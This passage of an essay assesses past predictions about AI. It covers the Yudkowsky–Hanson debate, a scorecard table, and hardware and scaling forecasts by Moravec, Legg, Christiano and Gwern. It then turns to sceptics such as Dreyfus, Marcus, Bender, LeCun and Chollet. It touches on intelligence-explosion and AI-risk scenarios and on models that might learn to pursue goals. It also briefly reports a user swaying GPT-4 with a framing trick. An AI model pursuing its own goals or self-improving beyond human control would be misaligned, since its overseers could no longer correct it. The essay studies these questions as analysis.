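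One commenter defended him with a thought experiment that compared sending only today's chips back to 2008, with no explanation of how to use them for AI, to sending only today's research papers. The commenter thought that researchers who received the papers would get a long way with the computers they had and would soon buy more, while researchers who received the chips would first have to invent the methods. If so, the methods matter more. But in the thought experiment researchers receive the methods in the papers, whereas in reality they had to discover them, often by trying things on powerful hardware.

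Another commenter pointed out that by 2023 people could run a respectable language model on a laptop. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it. The scorer replied that laptop models were far worse than the best ones, and that Yudkowsky had described a mind that could learn on a desktop computer, not just run on one.

Yudkowsky attributes the heavy use of computing power in recent progress to researchers not being clever enough to do without it. This could be true. The human brain uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, so intelligence evidently doesn't require a data centre. But he offered this explanation after the hardware had proved decisive. It would be more persuasive if researchers matched today's best models on a 2008 desktop, which is a demanding but possible test.

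### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson also thought that AI would need the enormous amount of knowledge and practice that people have built up over thousands of years. He argued that the rest of humanity would still outcompete a group of people who had better brains but were left alone in a forest. Yudkowsky put more weight on the design of the brain, pointing out that people overtook other animals even though those animals had millions of years longer to develop their skills.

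In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself Go without human games, as evidence for his side. He summed up his position as "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". He added that anyone who had expected human knowledge to slow AI down would now have to say that the real world contains lessons that even a much faster learner could not pick up quickly.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was only weak evidence, because he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without human knowledge. His reply is reasonable because few real-world problems can be scored as easily as a game of Go.

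The scorer added that DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II had to learn from human games before it could improve by playing itself. The scorer said the same of OpenAI's Dota 2 program, but this appears to be a mistake, since OpenAI trained that program through self-play from random starting parameters. That leaves StarCraft, which is not much of a counterexample on its own.

Language models are a much better example for Hanson's side. Developers trained GPT-4 on a large share of everything people have written, and the scorer thought Hanson gets a modest win if such models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for general intelligence. One commenter would have given him the point outright, because the most useful systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

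Since then, developers have increasingly trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned. But they still train models on human text first. Hanson was right about how machines would first become broadly competent, though Yudkowsky may still be right about how they go beyond that.

### A few insights or thousands

Yudkowsky thought a small number of insights separated the AI of the time from human-level intelligence. In the 2011 debate he guessed about ten, and said one or two might matter most. Hanson thought useful technologies need thousands of small improvements.

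Hanson supported this with the story of Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computer tools to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, decades before most people used any of them. If a few brilliant ideas and a cycle of self-improvement were enough to take over the world, Engelbart's team should have had a good chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because he would still have lacked the countless small improvements that make it work well.

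Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had not fed back into themselves strongly enough. They made Engelbart's team somewhat more productive but not more intelligent.

The scorer leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the main idea of the transformer is simple and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in using far more computing power, along with a lot of engineering to make that possible. The dispute is hard to settle without agreeing on what counts as an insight, because people can describe the decision to build a much larger network as a great insight, a small improvement or simply more spending.

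### Did Yudkowsky predict GPT-3?

In a later discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky claimed that GPT-3 had vindicated him against Hanson. He recalled arguing that people can design cars even though the brain has a part for vision but no "Car Design Cortex". He took this as a hint that a general system can handle many fields without a special part for each. He said that Hanson had expected separate training for separate fields, but that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis", since GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had argued for and generalised more.

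The scorer searched the whole book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" but could not find this argument. The book doesn't include every comment on the original posts, so Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but readers can't confirm from the book alone that he made the prediction.

Yudkowsky did make a related prediction, about the breadth of AI abilities. On 3 December 2008, he rejected the idea that the future would hold many AIs, each with human-level common sense in one field and none competent in general. He compared this to a global economy that can make toasters but no dishwashers or light bulbs. He thought an AI that could do a human job such as biological research would need abilities that would also let it learn many other jobs. This prediction fits language models well. He presented the view he rejected as his best guess at what Hanson believed, and warned that he might have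 misunderstood him.

Yudkowsky's prediction did not specify whether the broad system would have a simple design. In 2002 he had described general intelligence as a complicated system of specialised parts, and if he still believed this in 2008, GPT-3 should have surprised him too. His words to Ngo suggest that it did. When an outcome is further along an axis than two people expected, the one who was closer was still wrong. On the scorer's test, Yudkowsky therefore deserves some credit over Hanson, but not for having predicted GPT-3.

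### The futures he allowed and ruled out

In the same post of 3 December, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that would count against him. One, which he considered possible but unlikely, was that programmers would build a mind that performed many tasks well but couldn't do AI research. Such a mind would progress fairly smoothly, because researchers would be driving its improvement, and it might already be using huge amounts of hardware. He said that this would count "as a hit against me to some degree".

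That describes language models up to about 2024 well. Researchers improved them gradually with enormous amounts of hardware, and the models did not redesign themselves. By his own rule, this should count against his prediction.

He also said we should not see programmers push a mind smoothly up to the human level, then to the level of a very clever person, and then a little further, while it still doesn't understand its own workings well enough to set off an intelligence explosion. It is too early to say whether this has happened, because models may have passed the best people in parts of mathematics but not yet as researchers. If they become clearly better than people in most fields and their progress stays smooth, his prediction will have been wrong.

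Even that would partly support the feasibility premise, because people would have built something slightly more intelligent than humans. It would also show that his account of the route was wrong, because no intelligence explosion had followed.

### Hanson's estimate of slow progress

Hanson made a bad forecast of his own about the pace of AI. In the 2010s he described asking experienced AI researchers how far their subfields had come in the previous 20 years. They typically said about 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human-level ability, and most had not noticed any acceleration. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

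These were informal conversations with a small number of people, and the calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. That assumption conflicts with Hanson's own view that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough, since someone who held that view and expected hardware to keep getting cheaper had reason to expect progress to speed up. Hanson was right that cheap hardware mattered most, but he overestimated how long it would take to produce results.

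### The overall score

The scorer concluded that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky, but accepted that a reader who weighed the issues differently could call it a draw or a large win for Hanson. The results also favored Hanson's general method of testing a theory on familiar cases before applying it to the distant future. His successful predictions about shared designs came from ordinary economics, whereas Yudkowsky's mistaken predictions about hardware came from his own interpretation of human evolution.

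Not everyone accepted the verdict. One commenter thought Yudkowsky came off better overall, even though he had dismissed large and simple networks, because his other arguments were easier to repair. Another thought it was too early to judge most of the issues. A third argued that a prediction may be closer to a horoscope than a forecast if people still disagree about whether it came true after the results are in.

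Most of these predictions were about the route to superintelligence, and nearly all of them could have failed without giving much reason to think it is impossible.

| Claim | Date | Outcome by October 2026 | Premise or route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: people will probably build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 | 1965 | Wrong | Premise, with a date |
| Good: the first one will probably use a very large neural net | 1965 | Right about the leading systems so far | Route |
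| Good: going from human-level to ultraintelligent will cost about twice as much | 1965 | Unsupported by scaling laws | Premise |
| Yudkowsky: a 2008 desktop could run a human-level mind | 2008 | Untested | Route |
| Yudkowsky: Cyc will not work | 2008 | Right | Route |
| Hanson: brain emulation is slightly more likely to come before hand-coded AI | 2008 | Looks wrong | Route |
| Hanson: AI designs will converge and developers will share improvements | 2008 | Right about designs, disputed for learned knowledge | Route |
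| Yudkowsky: an AI that can do a demanding human job will be able to learn many | 2008 | Fits language models | Route |
| Yudkowsky: smooth progress driven by researchers is unlikely | 2008 | Wrong so far | Route |
| Yudkowsky: about ten insights are missing | 2011 | Disputed | Route |
| Hanson: AI will depend on knowledge that people have accumulated | 2011 | Right about language models, wrong about Go | Route |
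| Yudkowsky: algorithms will matter more than hardware | 2013 | Wrong so far | Route |
| Hanson: at past rates, human-level AI is two to four centuries away | 2010s | Looks much too slow | Timing |
| Bostrom: there are five paths to superintelligence | 2014 | Fastest progress on AI, others still open | Both |

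## Who expected computing power and scaling to suffice

Yudkowsky rejected attempts to forecast AI from the growth of computing power, but other people had been making them since the 1970s, and some came much closer to predicting the route that developers eventually took. We can partly credit the feasibility premise for these forecasts only if the forecasters derived them from it. Most started from something more specific, such as a hardware trend or a theory of how machines learn.

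### Moravec and the million-fold gap

Hans Moravec (1976) first argued at length for computing power in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, while he was a doctoral student in robotics at Stanford. He blamed AI's disappointing progress on computers that were about a million times less powerful than a brain. He compared the problem to flight. An engineer with a weak engine has to get the aerodynamics almost perfect, but with a strong enough engine even a shingle will fly, and the engineer can refine the design later. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on shortcuts to save computation that might not exist.

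Moravec also argued that intelligence must be fairly easy to produce, because it had evolved several times. He described an octopus that studied a lobster in a corked fishbowl, went back to its lair several times, then came out and pulled the cork. This argument supports the feasibility premise, but it does not show that computing power was what researchers lacked. For that claim, Moravec relied on his comparison of brains and computers.

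Moravec's supervisor, John McCarthy, a founder of AI, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, and he thought existing computers might already be enough if people programmed them well. He conceded that the shortest path might include Moravec's million-fold increase. Both men believed that people could build human-level AI, so that belief cannot explain why Moravec's forecast was better.

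Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. Moravec multiplied this by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times as large as the retina. By extending the fall in the price of computing, he predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He also attributed the field's slow start to limited computing power. From 1960 to 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed, because researchers were working on ever cheaper machines.

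Moravec had changed his forecast several times by then. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the computing power in ten years. When no such effort happened, he moved the date to about 2000, and in the mid-1980s to 2020 or 2030. His estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold over the same period. He made these changes because his earlier expectations had failed, but he had settled on the last date decades before language models arrived.

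The hardware forecast has proved largely accurate, since graphics cards costing one or two thousand dollars now do roughly 100 trillion simple calculations a second. But developers need much more computing power to train a language model. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day. A machine with the power that Moravec attributed to the brain would have needed about a century to complete that training.

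Moravec partly anticipated this. In 1998 he noted that programs for reading text and recognising speech increasingly learned from examples, and he suggested that big computers could process large training sets and copy the results into many smaller machines. But he doubted that anyone would use the most powerful supercomputers to imitate a person, because human labour was so cheap. In a discussion of his article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Robin Hanson asked whether the argument implied that society should give supercomputers to a few AI researchers and fire the rest. OpenAI later did something like giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

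Moravec expected robots to develop from the bottom up, much as animal brains had, and he listed social interaction, walking and using hands among the last human abilities that machines would match. He did not foresee that text would come first. Language models can hold a good conversation, while robots still struggle with housework.

Hans Moravec expected intelligent machines to displace people, but he wasn't trying to prevent it. An early version of his argument, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, described these machines as the last step in a revolution in the nature of life, which might completely replace evolution based on DNA. In 1998 he compared advancing computers to a flood and proposed building arks.

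The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the hardware argument famous. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted human-level AI by 2029. Like Moravec, he based his forecast on trends in the price of computing and an estimate of how much computation the brain performs. He expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, which has contributed little to language models.

### Why predicting text and compressing it are the same task

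The computer scientists Matt Mahoney and Marcus Hutter argued that a program that could compress ordinary text well enough would have to be intelligent. Compressing text is closer to the task on which developers train language models.

To compress a text is to store it in fewer bits without losing anything. A good compressor gives short codes to likely strings and long codes to unlikely ones. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, the ideal code for that word has log₂(1/*p*) bits. Suppose that after "roses are" a model gives "red" a probability of 1/2 and "rod" a probability of 1/1,024. Then "red" costs one bit and "rod" costs ten. Over a whole text, the cost is

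log₂(1/*p*₁) + log₂(1/*p*₂) + … + log₂(1/*p*ₙ).

Arithmetic coding gets within about one bit of this total. It represents every possible text as a segment of the line from 0 to 1, whose length is the text's probability. To store a text, a program writes a binary number that falls in that text's segment, and longer segments need fewer digits. To recover the text, a second program runs the same model and checks which segment contains the number. A better predictor therefore makes a better compressor. The reverse also holds, because a compressor's code lengths imply probabilities.

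Developers of language models measure prediction error with the same formula, averaged over the text, and call the result the loss. When they train a network to reduce its loss, they are training it to compress text.

Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, connected this to Turing's test. If a machine knew how probable every string of human text was, it could work out the probability of any answer *a* to a question *q*:

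P(*a* | *q*) = P(*qa*) / P(*q*).

A program that knew how likely a person was to give each possible answer could choose its answers with the same frequencies, and a judge could not tell the two apart. Mahoney made a version of this argument in 1999, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*. He expected programs to learn from raw text, because hand-built databases such as Cyc had failed. He admitted that nobody knew whether raw text would be enough, but noted that a blind person can learn from others that the sky is blue.

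Mahoney described the goal of training language models almost exactly, but he did not want to scale up the amount of text. His benchmark was one gigabyte of Wikipedia, roughly as much language as a person processes in a lifetime. He thought more text would produce worse models, because a program could count how often each phrase occurred instead of learning grammar and meaning. Developers have since trained models on thousands of times as much text, and the models can handle sentences nobody has written before.

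Hutter's theory was more general. In 2000 he proved that an ideal agent in an unknown environment would assume that the shortest program consistent with its observations was generating them. No computer can run this agent, but the proof connects compression with acting well, not just with imitating people. Since 2006 he has offered a prize for compressing Wikipedia text. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* explains that the size of the decompression program counts against the entrant, which stops anyone from hiding the text inside it. This also penalises large trained networks, since GPT-3 takes up hundreds of gigabytes and the file to compress is only one gigabyte. An entrant can avoid the penalty by submitting an untrained network that learns as it reads, but the largest such networks are too slow for the contest.

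Mahoney and Hutter both relied on theories of prediction and learning. Mahoney's theory did not require the feasibility premise, and his argument is about matching people, so its success provides little evidence about whether machines can surpass them. Hutter thought compression could be part of the theoretical foundation of superintelligence. Both meant their contests to get more people to work on the problem, not to serve as warnings.

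### Even odds by 2028

Shane Legg, Hutter's former doctoral student, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2009 he drew a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI. According to AIgazine, it peaked near 2025 and averaged about 2028. According to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he announced on his blog at the end of 2011 that he gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. A curve with a long tail of late dates reaches even odds before its average, but here the difference is probably only about a year.

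The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that Legg still puts the chance at 50 per cent by 2028, now for "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects it to take another three to six years to build an AI with the full range of human abilities, including the ability to devise new scientific theories. Sceptics could reasonably ask whether minimal AGI is easier to achieve than what he meant in 2009.

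Legg based his forecast largely on the growth of computing power, and his work with Hutter gave him a theory of what more powerful machines would be doing. In a 2011 interview for LessWrong, he called AI his number one risk for the century. He is the best early example of someone who expected computing power to bring general AI soon and thought it dangerous. But he did not say that a network trained to predict text would be the first to achieve it, and DeepMind spent its first decade mainly on game-playing agents and ideas from neuroscience.

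### Christiano's case for preparing

In his 2016 essay "Prosaic AI Alignment", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build general AI without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He suggested that a large neural network might reproduce people's quick judgements, and that developers could add memory and train the system by rewarding success.

Christiano thought known methods could plausibly produce general AI, but he did not predict that they would. His main argument was about research priorities. If general AI depended on some unknown idea, safety researchers would have trouble preparing for it, but if it used known methods, they could start work at once on existing systems. This argument holds even if known methods have only a modest chance of success, so he deserves less credit as a forecaster than if he had made an outright prediction.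 He did, however, identify the route beforehand, in an argument about AI risk. He based his view on what neural networks could already do. The premise that superintelligence can be built would not by itself have given him a reason to favor known methods over unknown ones.

### The scaling laws

In January 2020, four months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They had trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a regular curve:

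L(N) = (N_c/N)^a.

Here N is the number of parameters, N_c is a constant, and *a* is about 0.076. The formula assumes that the model gets enough data and training. If a developer makes the model ten times larger, N_c cancels out:

L(10N)/L(N) = 10^(−0.076) ≈ 0.84.

The loss falls by about 16 per cent. A second tenfold increase leaves 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70 per cent of the original loss. To halve it, the developer needs about 9,000 times as many parameters. (The exponent of about 0.05 used earlier is for computing power, not parameters.)

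The formula cannot hold at every scale, because it implies that a large enough model would have almost no loss. Nobody can predict text perfectly, since writers often have several equally good ways to continue a sentence. The formula also doesn't explain why the loss falls. Kaplan and his colleagues found it by measuring networks, not by deriving it from the feasibility premise or a theory of intelligence.

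GPT-3 tested the trend. It had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2, and its loss stayed close to the curve for smaller models. Some well-informed people had expected the curve to flatten. One of them, the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2020), admits in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he had thought further scaling might be hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters.

The scaling laws were less reliable as practical advice. Kaplan and his colleagues recommended putting most of any extra computing power into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that training data should grow about as fast as model size.

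### From lower loss to new abilities

Gwern gives an example of how little an ability can lower a model's loss. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, one model guesses at random between "he" and "she", while another always gets the pronoun right. Readers would easily notice the difference, but averaged over the whole sentence it is less than 0.02 bits per character. Mistakes such as describing a dead character as alive ten sentences later affect the loss even less.

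A forecaster who knows that the loss will fall by 16 per cent does not know whether the improvement will come from the model learning to reason or from it learning more names and dates.

Long tasks make the relationship even harder to predict. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99 per cent, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement at each step can therefore look like a new ability that appeared suddenly.

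GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not, but nobody had a formula that connected this ability with the size of the fall in loss between the two models. Gwern says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure uses base-2 logarithms and the second appears to use natural logarithms. In the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Gwern knew of no one who had predicted GPT-3's specific abilities, and at the end of 2020 he found almost no researcher willing to say what larger models would be able to do.

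Gwern did have a general reason to expect progress. As a model learns to predict text, it starts with easy patterns, such as which letters are common and which words exist. After that, it can improve only by getting harder things right, including grammar, facts, characters' motives and the steps of an argument. He inferred that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it. But he admits that he did not find this convincing until GPT-3, because a model might need more text than exists, or might keep memorising facts without learning to reason.

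The strong scaling hypothesis, as he describes it, is that training ever larger versions of a suitable network design will produce more sophisticated behaviour. He was very sceptical of it when he became interested in AI in 2004, but in 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." His essay therefore fitted his view to GPT-3 after the fact, but it also made predictions. He expected models with trillions of parameters to be possible and useful, and he thought they could become part of systems that learn from rewards and take actions. Both predictions have held up well. He also thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race, because OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to copy it, but several of them trained similar models within two years.

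Gwern was also worried about AI risk. He thought researchers' public reassurances were worthless because they would have given the same ones whether or not scaling worked. In a later appendix, he argued that models trained only to predict could learn to pursue goals. He based his view of scaling on experiments and a theory of learning.

### Whether the risk-minded community predicted it

Proponents can reply that some of these people belonged to the community that worried about superintelligence, so the community predicted the route. Besides Legg, Christiano and Gwern, they can point to Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared the brain's processing power with hardware trends and gave reasons to expect superhuman AI within the first third of this century. They can also point to Dario Amodei, who worked on AI safety before he co-wrote the scaling laws paper.

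This is a good answer to the claim that everyone worried about AI missed deep learning. It is a weaker argument for the premise, because a large community with many opinions will usually include someone who turns out to be right. If 100 people each choose one of ten routes at random, about ten will choose the one that succeeds, but their success isn't evidence for the beliefs that all 100 share. Yudkowsky, the community's most prominent writer, had expected a different route.

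A better test would compare the community's expectations with those of other AI researchers. If 20 per cent of people who worried about superintelligence in 2015 had expected scaling to work, and only 5 per cent of other AI researchers had, the worried group's shared outlook might have helped them foresee it. Nobody seems to have collected such figures. Gwern names Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Legg and Amodei as people who foresaw the rise of deep learning. All five had confidence in neural networks and computing power, but they disagreed about the danger. Legg and Amodei took it seriously early on, while Moravec welcomed the machines he expected to replace us, and Schmidhuber has long played down fears of extinction.

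That confidence was not widely shared, even among people who built neural networks. New Savanna (2026) quotes a researcher who spent months at Oxford designing elaborate networks, until a simple system with far more computing power beat them in early 2021. The researcher discovered only afterwards that Moravec had made the case for computing power in 1976.

Some of the forecasters also helped to make their forecasts come true. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, said that the methods already existed and that people had lacked data, computing power and the conviction that combining them would work. Believers in scaling raised the money to test it, so the test happened sooner than it would have otherwise. But GPT-3 also depended on larger networks being more capable, which their conviction could not change.

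## What sceptics predicted machines or language models could not do

Some of the sceptics' predictions are easier to check than the proponents' forecasts, because a claim that machines will never do something is wrong as soon as a machine does it. How much such a mistake matters for the feasibility premise depends on what the sceptic was denying.

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorted the objections to worrying about AI into six groups. Three of the objections concern feasibility: that superintelligence is impossible, that no obvious path leads from current AI to AGI, and that self-improvement is impossible. Only the first contradicts the claim that superintelligence can be built. A sceptic who sees no path from current AI may expect people to find a different approach, and one who rejects self-improvement may expect people to build superintelligence slowly. Yampolskiy compares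 sceptics with people who deny climate change. This is unfair to many of them, since he concedes that nobody can yet run tests on a superintelligence.

### Claims about every machine

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI for half a century, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people rely on bodily skills and a sense of what matters in a situation, which they cannot write down as facts and rules. He concluded that a computer that follows explicit rules would never match people. In a 1965 report he wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and two years later a program called Mac Hack beat him. Dreyfus replied that he had described only the programs of the time.

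Language models support part of Dreyfus's case, because developers achieved fluent conversation without writing down the rules for it. But in the 1992 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, he argued that a neural network would need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. He left open that somebody might build an artificial creature with the right kind of body. Language models have neither a body nor human needs, yet they usually continue a pattern in the way people intended. Dreyfus died in 2017, before he could comment on them.

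In "There Is No General AI" (2019), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argued that no computer could master human dialogue, for mathematical reasons. They reasoned that a program that learns from examples needs a sample that resembles the inputs it will receive later. Conversation comes from human brains, which are complex systems that keep changing, so they concluded that no sample of past conversations is good enough. They extended the argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release.

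In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat by text for five minutes with a human and a machine at once and then say which was which. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, the judges took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith kept their thesis in a second edition that year, and they could answer that five minutes is short. But they seem to require too much of a machine, which can hold a conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Similarly, a program can easily generate weather that looks realistic, though nobody can predict next year's weather.

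Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, answer such claims by pointing out that people a generation ago would have thought much of today's AI impossible. This is a reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but people then also expected some things that still haven't happened.

### What deep learning was supposed to lack

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks people can build AGI, but not with deep learning alone. In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), he listed ten limits of deep learning. For example, it needed too much data, transferred poorly to new problems, struggled with open-ended inference and gave answers that nobody could fully trust. He concluded that researchers would have to add other techniques, especially programs that manipulate symbols according to rules.

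Some of these limits have shrunk a great deal. In 2020 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about someone who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, and drinks it out of thirst. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker died. Leading models now rarely make mistakes like this.

In March 2022 Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better than GPT-3 on almost every test. Marcus has replied that he never said progress would stop, and that the wall he meant was reliability. The essay does discuss reliability, and models still produce confident-sounding falsehoods. But anyone who relied on the title would have expected much less progress than there was. The complaint that models are not reliable enough can also stay true for decades while they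 steadily improve, unless the critic says how reliable they need to be.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, was more cautious in her paper "Why AI Is Harder Than We Think" (2021). She didn't name anything that deep learning could never do, so no result could strictly refute her. The paper describes four fallacies, including the assumption that success at a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence. That assumption looks less like a fallacy now, because developers got broad competence by making networks better at the single task of predicting text.

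In 2023 Mitchell's group gave people and GPT-4 simple puzzles about concepts such as "inside" and "above". People got 91 per cent right and GPT-4 got 33 per cent. By 2025 the best models matched people's accuracy on puzzles given as text, so her group also asked for the rule behind each answer. The models were more likely than people to give a rule based on superficial features that happened to work. This result is useful because a model that relies on such features should fail when they change, which other researchers can test.

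### Bender and Koller's tests of GPT-2

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in "Climbing towards NLU" (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They define form as the sequences of words, and meaning as the relation between those words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

Bender and Koller imagine two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk easily. When A describes a catapult she has designed, the octopus can congratulate her because B often did. Then a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. Bender and Koller say the octopus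 cannot help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are.

In an appendix they tried this on GPT-2. They gave it A's plea about the bear, and its continuations were fluent but gave her no workable plan. They then asked it to complete "Three plus five equals" and printed five continuations. They concluded that GPT-2 could not do the sum, and argued that no pure language model could.

OpenAI had published its results for GPT-3 a few weeks before Bender and Koller presented the paper in July 2020. GPT-3 was a pure language model, trained only to predict text. Given some worked examples, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right, about 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about 9 per cent of five-digit ones. The steep fall suggests that it had not learned a general method for adding, but it could easily add three and five. Later models also give sensible advice about bears,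 such as backing away slowly and making yourself look large.

Bender still makes the argument about meaning. In a 2023 essay she asks readers to imagine being locked in a library where every book is in Thai, with no pictures or translations. With enough time they might learn to produce plausible Thai, but she thinks they would never understand it. On this view, a machine's good answers do not show that it understands, because readers supply the meaning.

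That may be right, but if GPT-2's bad answers in the appendix were evidence that it had not learned meaning, good answers from a later model must be evidence that the later model has. If answers were never evidence about meaning, the tests had no point. And if a machine can give good answers without understanding them, a lack of understanding does not prevent people from building a machine that gives much better answers than they do.

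### LeCun's object on a table

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, gave a more specific example on the Lex Fridman podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said this was obvious to people, but he believed no text in the world explained it, so a machine trained only on text would never learn it, even if it was as powerful as a "GPT-5000".

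By the end of that year, users reported that ChatGPT could answer the question. The training text for its underlying model ended in 2021, so it could not have included LeCun's remark. His claim was wrong on either reading. Physics textbooks explain how friction carries an object along. Even if no text had stated this particular fact, a model could have inferred it from the many stories in which people move trays, carts and boats with things on them.

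A correct answer to one question is still weak evidence of a grasp of physics. An object on a table does not always move with the table when someone pushes it. Friction can accelerate the object by at most μ*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures how well the two surfaces grip. If μ is 0.4, the object slides once the table accelerates at more than about 3.9 metres per second squared. A ball would roll almost at once. A better test would vary the push, the surface and the object's shape.

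LeCun tried a variation of this sort himself in 2023, with a problem about seven gears meshed in a ring. None of the gears can move, because neighbouring gears must turn in opposite directions, which is impossible in a ring with an odd number of gears. One user got GPT-4 to answer correctly by telling it that the problem came from LeCun, who doubted its abilities. GPT-4 could evidently solve the problem, but not reliably.

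He has since relied on a more general argument. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second. That makes roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times as much as the text used to train a large language model. However, much of what a child sees does not change from one second to the next. Children born blind receive none of this data and still grow up to be intelligent.

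LeCun believes people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, but he thinks this will require systems that learn to predict the physical world from video and other sensory data. He left Meta to start a company that builds such systems. His mistake about the table is therefore evidence about what models can learn from text, but not about whether superintelligence is possible.

### Chollet against the intelligence explosion

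François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" (November 2017) that an AI slightly better than people could not design ever better successors and quickly surpass humanity. Yudkowsky responded to the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when one averages over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that the real world is not a random selection of possible problems, and he illustrated this with coins. After *M* heads and *N* tails, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next toss a probability of heads of

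(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

Laplace's rule puts the probability of heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. It learns the bias of any coin, whereas a rule that always gives 73 per cent works for only one kind. But if the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule will settle on one-third, while a person will see the pattern and predict each toss. The argument for superintelligence requires only that some methods work in many more of the situations that actually occur than others do, as these examples show.

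Chollet pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that even Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his life shows little about what such a brain could do. Likewise, the smartest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket did not show that humans would never reach the moon.

Chollet had a better argument, that science already builds on its own results but advances only at a steady pace, because research gets harder and researchers have to spend longer learning what is already known. Thorstad later developed a similar case in more detail. In his reply, Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he thought would not hold back a single unified AI. He gave no evidence for this.

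Language models have since weakened an argument made by Chollet and one made by Yudkowsky. Chollet argued that all known intelligent systems were highly specialised, and that the AI of 2017 was confined to extremely narrow tasks such as Go. AI is no longer confined to such tasks. Yudkowsky relied heavily on AlphaGo Zero's success without training on human games, and he saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass people at reasoning and science in the same way. Developers of language models have instead had to start from an enormous amount of human writing.

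Chollet's main claim, that no intelligence explosion will occur, is still untested. ARC Prize, an organisation he co-founded, now says it is exploring how to measure recursive self-improvement. Chollet also wrote in 2017 that civilisation would eventually create superhuman AI.

### Brooks's dated predictions

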